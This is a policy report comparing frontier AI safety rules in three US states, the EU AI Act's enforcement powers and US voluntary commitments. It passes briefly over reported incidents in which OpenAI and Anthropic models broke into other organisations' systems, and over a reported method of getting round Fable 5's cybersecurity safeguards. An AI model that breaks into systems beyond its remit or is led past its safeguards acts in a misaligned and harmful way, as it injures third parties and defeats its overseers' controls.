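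The bill changed a great deal before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in an early version, private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The legislature dropped both ideas. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, but it doesn't decide the case.

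This is probably better for victims, who would have had to overcome a private body's certificate, but it also removed developers' strongest reason to volunteer.

The companion act, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting a covered audit in California. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to its official summary, the final act bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit, and bars audits where a conflict of interest could reasonably be expected to impair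 independence.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Illinois developers must begin hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, a year before its register is due. They will therefore choose their first auditors without much help from California, and it is uncertain whether enough competent auditors will exist by then. Virginia is further behind; its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law for AI auditors, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

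### One developer in 2027

Suppose a company in San Francisco had $600 million in revenue in 2026. In March 2027, it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to customers in all three states.

| When | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 January 2027 | Safety framework published and in use | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| Release day in March 2027 | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
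| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of risks from internal use | The same | The same |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| From 1 January 2028 | No new duty | No new duty | Safety framework and yearly audit |

The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. New York and Illinois have also copied California's requirement to warn of imminent danger to life within 24 hours.

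By the end of 2027 the company will have sent or published a fair number of documents, but no state will have required an outsider to check whether it ran the tests in its transparency report, whether it reported the results accurately, whether its safeguards work, or whether it protects its model weights as promised. Officials will have read what the company sent them. An attorney general could investigate further, but would need a reason to start.

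The Illinois audit may never cover the March release. The act doesn't specify what period the first audit must cover, so a developer could argue that the period begins in 2028. The developer may well have replaced the model by then.

The outcome also depends heavily on revenue. If the company had earned $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, it would not have counted as large when it released the same model. It would have had to publish a few basic facts about the model and report any critical safety incident to the states. It would not have needed a safety framework or registration until January 2028, or an Illinois auditor until about the end of March 2028. All three laws therefore share a weakness in coverage, because a company can release such a model before it counts as large.

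### Is the patchwork costly and weak?

Critics object that state laws, taken together, are confusing and expensive. *The AI Terrible Ten*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls state and local AI rules a "regulatory briar patch". President Trump's executive order against state AI laws warns of 50 different regimes that would be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers with no obvious stake in the argument, similarly describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork".

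The cost argument is fairly weak so far for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' statutes use the same core template and share long passages word for word. The San Francisco company could write one framework and one transparency report for all three states if they were detailed enough for New York and machine-readable for Illinois. It would have to register twice, pay two states' administrative costs and send its internal-use summaries to three agencies. These burdens are modest for a company with $600 million in revenue, and start-ups below the revenue threshold avoid nearly all of them.

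The patchwork argument would be stronger if later states wrote different rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills with foreign approaches, finds that states still disagree on key definitions and scope. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds a growing consensus among state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, but it covers AI laws of every kind, so it is only weak evidence about frontier safety. Illinois seems to accept the patchwork argument within its own borders, because SB 315 bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

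The criticism that the state laws are weak is harder to answer, because the fines are small and the most demanding check, the Illinois audit, doesn't start until 2028. A national regulator could in principle inspect every developer under one set of rules, which is a reason for Congress to pass a stronger law. It hasn't passed one. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who wrote after the White House's September accord with AI companies, describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before deployment, and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Removing the state rules now would reduce developers' duties without adding federal ones.

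### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a larger bill a provision that would have restricted state AI laws. House Republicans then considered adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill but backed off, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

Trump's executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to win in court or use the funding cuts to persuade legislatures to change their laws. Even so, New York and Illinois both completed their laws after the order.

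The Great American AI Act, a bill in Congress, would combine federal safety rules with a broad override of state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thought the override would make the bill do more harm than good as written, and he argued for fixing it.

The state laws allow federal standards to replace some or all of their requirements. New York and California would let a developer follow a suitable federal standard on incident reporting instead of their own. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard requires independent audits that are about as strict as its own or stricter. Congress could override this condition along with the rest of the act.

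## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

European Union law lets officials test frontier models and take them off the market. None of the three American state laws allows either. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024 to regulate many kinds of AI, from chatbots to software that sorts job applications. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

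Those rules have applied to developers since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so its enforcement record covers only four months.

### Which models the Act covers

SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

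The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue threshold, so the start-ups that SB 53 largely exempts would owe the full set of duties in Europe. Because training compute is a crude measure of danger, a developer may argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

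A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the other duties that come with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find its weaknesses and misuse it;
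- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. Developers of all general-purpose models, including smaller ones, must also keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

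The Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The duty to assess and reduce risk leaves open how much work developers must do, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission lets developers show compliance with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

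Signatories to the safety chapter must write a safety framework, much as they do in California. They also promise to base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes this part of the Code in a comparison with companies' own frameworks.

Each company decides for itself what counts as acceptable risk, which is also the main weakness of SB 53. The Code does more to limit this weakness because signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so the regulator can dispute a weak definition. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process.

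The AI Office also chairs a group of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. In July 2026 it told them that a developer's risk assessment should take account of how people actually use a model after release, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It will also now accept "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards when similarly dangerous models are already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Otherwise, the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. The Act does fairly well on the upkeep test because officials can tighten the reading of a clause within months.

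### Who signed the safety chapter

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act requires. Meta must still comply with the Act, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. In practice, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy each duty. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, says the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that don't sign. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) says signatories can expect less scrutiny and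 smaller fines.

Meta has so far faced no visible consequences for not signing the code of practice. It is also unclear whether signatories deserve lighter scrutiny, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and both had models break into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has a series of options, which become more severe:

1. **Talk to the developer.** The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice". It has held them since 2025 and says it will use its other powers where they aren't enough.
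2. **Request information.** Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).
3. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so.
4. **Order corrective measures.** Article 93 lets it tell a developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk. An order to reduce a systemic risk has to rest on an evaluation that raised serious concern, so the Commission can't skip the testing.
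5. **Restrict the model.** It can limit the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
6. **Fine the developer.** The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, disobeying an order, and refusing access to a model. The same ceiling applies to all four, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by withholding information or access.

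#### A fine worked through

Suppose that in 2027 the Commission finds that a developer negligently failed to assess a model's ability to break into computer systems, and that the developer's worldwide turnover in 2026 was €20 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of that turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the Commission could fine the developer up to €600 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

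For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies. That is 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

Basing fines on the preceding year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If the larger developer's sales tripled to €60 billion in 2027, a fine of €600 million would equal 1% of that year's sales. The fine would still be large enough to pass the test of consequence easily, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

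Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-protection company, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Draft procedural rules would also give the Commission plenty of time to build a case. It would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

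### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets.

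One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

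It isn't entirely clear whether the requests were binding. They were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though they risk a fine if their answer is misleading. But requests to developers of general-purpose models are made under Article 91, and developers can be fined under Article 101 for not complying with them. A frontier developer that ignored the request would probably be taking a serious risk.

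In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the questions included whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

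By early December, the Commission had therefore requested information but had not announced any evaluation, corrective order or fine. Four months is not long for a case of this kind, and the requests seem to have been necessary. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information.

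### Can the AI Office test a frontier model?

The Commission had little direct access to frontier models before August. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after "four to five meetings", according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already examined Mythos. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, but it needs people and equipment to make use of that access.

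The AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that the EU was adding another 38 people, but the Commission official told Soares that this was still a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

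The British institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although it has no comparable law to enforce. One explanation for the difference, quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, is that few experts in the field have European citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people just for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

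The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The EU deserves a pass on the verification test, though mostly for its legal powers until those environments are running.

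### Models that stay inside the company

It's unclear how far the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. But Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

The two can be reconciled if a developer's duties cover the development of any model it intends to sell. A company that trained a model purely to speed up its own research, and never offered it to anyone, might then have no duties to the EU. California would at least receive a periodic summary of the risks. The gap in EU oversight could be large, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months and may never sell some models.

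The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle the matter. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission takes that position and the courts accept it, the Act would cover much of what a laboratory does before it releases a model.

### How quickly incidents reach the AI Office

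The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for signatories, which run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
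| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Oddly, a developer has twice as long to report a death as to report the theft of a model. The list of incidents that must be reported is much broader than California's. It includes thefts of model weights even when nobody is injured and, if the Act covers the model, probably an AI agent's break-in at another company. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

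### How much the public learns

The public learns very little about safety from the Act. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, which mainly helps copyright holders. They give their technical documentation to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission didn't name the companies that received its August requests.

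California requires developers to disclose more to the public than the EU does, but the EU lets a regulator find out much more. Europeans can also read the documents that California requires, since they are online.

Outsiders also have few ways to trigger an investigation. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security, so a watchdog like the Midas Project couldn't use it to allege that a developer had ignored its own framework. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel. The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer.

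### Do the rules add safety?

Some developers say the EU's rules are burdensome and bring little benefit. When xAI signed the safety chapter, it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are milder, favouring safety standards that industry leads and governments oversee because practices change so quickly, according to Borak (2026) in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

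The case that the rules don't add safety is stronger than xAI's statement suggests. Most of the large signatories already had safety frameworks, so the Code may have added more paperwork than new safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been subject to the Act's duties for almost a year when they disclosed the break-ins.

On cost, the Commission says the Code reduces the administrative burden and gives developers more legal certainty than proving compliance in their own way would. On safety, Virkkunen argues that competition may push companies to release products they haven't tested enough. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

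This is a good argument for having rules, but it isn't evidence that these rules work. The break-ins don't show that they fail, because the Commission had no power to enforce them at the time. In a debate about Mythos in May, some members of the European Parliament warned that the EU lacked an adequate framework for the security risks of such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

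The Commission also has to weigh the American reaction. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups have urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls in early February 2027, when formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may have only just begun.

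## Company promises and the White House Accord: federal oversight of AI without a statute

No US federal statute requires a frontier developer to let anyone test its models or audit its conduct. Several bills would require this, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. As of September, nothing from the main House package had reached a floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package's safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside reviews and incident reports. In November, one of its two authors was still reworking it, and the other had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers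 in November, so the next serious attempt will probably come from the new Congress.

An executive order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government review of frontier models before release, but only for developers that agree to it, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The White House fact sheet for the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

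Federal oversight therefore depends mostly on what the companies promise. These promises are backed by federal powers over consumer protection and exports, which Congress created long before frontier AI existed.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company can change the promises it makes in its safety framework. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and was the first framework from a major developer. It originally included a pledge that if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't keep up with the dangers of its models, the company would stop training more capable ones until they did.

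Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Several companies now release similarly capable models within weeks of one another, so Anthropic may rarely have such a lead.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. It also noted that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company out of five or six would not delay the field for long. But the new version lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

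Anthropic has replaced the pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The company now discloses more than it did before but commits itself to less.

It didn't need anyone's permission for the change, and SB 53 doesn't require any.

#### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The company also decides when its promises apply. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with safeguards and Mythos 5 available to a more limited group with some of those safeguards lifted, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

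In the card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model might speed up a state laboratory's work on known pathogens without helping it to invent a new one. But the line between these two kinds of help is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic drew it, ran the tests and decided which side the model fell on. A developer also has a commercial interest in the answer, because crossing a threshold usually calls for stronger and more expensive safeguards.

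Outsiders could confirm fairly little of this. Anyone could read the card and check whether its reasoning was consistent. A customer could ask Fable 5 about dangerous biology, but a refusal would reveal something about the safeguards and almost nothing about the underlying model. Specialists with access to an unfiltered version, as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, could repeat the tests of biological knowledge.

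Anthropic said that before the release it had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safety systems with the US government, Britain's AI safety body and others, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Those tests help to show whether a user can get past the safeguards, but not whether the model could help to design a new weapon without them. No outside body had a duty to review Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 or to publish a second opinion.

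### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Five of the six companies are frontier developers, while Nvidia mainly makes chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

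The companies committed to four layers of control. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, a report in the conservative Western Journal, quotes most of the accord's text. Officials and signatories met again on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company will do | What the text leaves open | Date agreed in December |
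|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use, and stop them from hacking | How strict the controls must be | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | The team's size, and whether it can delay a release | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
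| External auditor or evaluator | Have it assess whether the controls operate as intended | Who qualifies, what they may see and who reads the results | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure problems are fixed | What it must do about a serious finding | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also covers training as well as deployment, unlike SB 53's transparency reports.

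#### What the Accord leaves open

The National Law Review, a legal news site, published an analysis of the accord's gaps. The signatories set no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no method of testing. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. It doesn't have to publish the audit report or send it to the government, so the public may have to take the company's word that it passed. No federal agency supervises compliance with the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

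The wording of the third layer is also weak because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a biosecurity filter to block 60% of dangerous requests and it does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. An auditor in Illinois will have the same problem with a vague safety framework, but Illinois at least has rules on auditors' independence and on publishing their findings.

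The Accord does have the advantage of speed. If the signatories meet the December dates, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could help the first Illinois auditors. The signatories accepted in the text that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

### What has happened since September

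By early December the signatories had mostly agreed on a timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further in one respect by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they made that promise before the Accord.

The new dates make some of the commitments easy to check. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an external auditor and who the auditor is. Other commitments are still loosely worded. A company that "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January hasn't broken its word if the committee meets in April. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company can set its own.

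Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton said two weeks later that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". The task force currently has no law to enforce. Clayton said it was considering mandatory incident reporting for developers, but covering all of them would probably require an act of Congress. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, which makes them due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of the signatories' deadlines.

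The administration's direction is hard to read. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's client note, contrasts the June order, under which the government itself would examine models before release, with the Accord's reliance on what Trump called "self-policing". Both are voluntary, but under the Accord the companies hire someone to examine their models.

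### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry, so the agency doesn't need an AI-specific law to do this.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a deception case has three elements. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. The people it misleads must be acting reasonably. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what those people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

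Suppose that in February 2027 a signatory tells its business customers that an outside auditor has confirmed its controls against hacking and biological misuse, when the auditor looked only at hacking. This would be a fairly simple case because the claim is specific and false, and a hospital or drug company might well rely on it when choosing a model.

A case against a company that called weak controls "robust" would be much harder to bring, because the FTC would need to show what a reasonable customer takes that word to mean. A company that openly announced it was leaving the Accord would probably not deceive anyone from then on, because deception law punishes false statements and doesn't usually force a company to keep a policy forever. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause was similarly public.

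The FTC could also struggle to show that a promise was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices, because most people who pay for a chatbot don't choose it for the developer's board committees. The risk that an AI model helps someone build a weapon falls mainly on people who never bought anything from the developer, and consumer law isn't designed for them. The FTC can also pursue a practice as unfair without pointing to a promise, but it then has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that aren't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

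A company's first FTC case often has mild consequences. The FTC typically obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat the conduct, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order. The order can still be valuable because it can require regular outside assessments for many years. The company that broke its voluntary promise would then be legally bound to submit to checks, though other companies would not be.

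#### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the Accord was signed, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and could end in civil penalties.

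In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency wants documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The demands run to 50 pages and also cover the companies' marketing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Marketing matters in a deception case because the FTC needs to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

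By late October the FTC had also demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and at other companies it didn't name. When the inquiry became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). No later step, such as a charge or a settlement, appears to have become public.

These demands are the strongest federal tool for finding out what happens inside a frontier developer, because companies can't simply decline to answer them. But the public sees the results only if the FTC brings a case or publishes something. The inquiry may also make work harder for outside checkers. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, a French trade report, says the inquiry concerns METR, a research group that has investigated developers' safety incidents at their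 invitation, among other organisations. Companies may become more careful about what they show such a group if its notes could end up with a regulator.

There is some reason to doubt how far the FTC will go. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the Accord and had said earlier in September that existing laws were more than sufficient for AI. An unnamed senior FTC official said that nothing in the inquiry should stand in the way of American companies in the race to superintelligence. Ferguson is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up partly to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He may do both jobs well, but he is helping to run the programme built on the Accord while also being the official who would have to sue a signatory for breaking it.

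State attorneys general have been quicker to sue. On 14 October, eight of them sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to harm, and they want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The complaints mention cybersecurity incidents but mostly concern users who say the product hurt them or their families. Consumer law handles that kind of harm best, so even a complete victory for the states would be little guide to how a court would treat a broken promise on biosecurity.

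### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government has forced a frontier model off the market once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company then disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

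*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce issued the directive under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules normally control the sale abroad of goods and technology with military uses. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology. Letting a Canadian software engineer use a restricted model in a Seattle office can therefore count as an export to Canada. The National Law Review describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

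The rule about foreigners led to a complete shutdown within hours, even though it allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens. This happened because an AI company doesn't usually know its users' nationality, and many customers reach a model through another firm's software.

According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the company had been told only verbally about one narrow method, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the problems it had seen minor and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Aydoğan Ağlarcı quotes the company as saying that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

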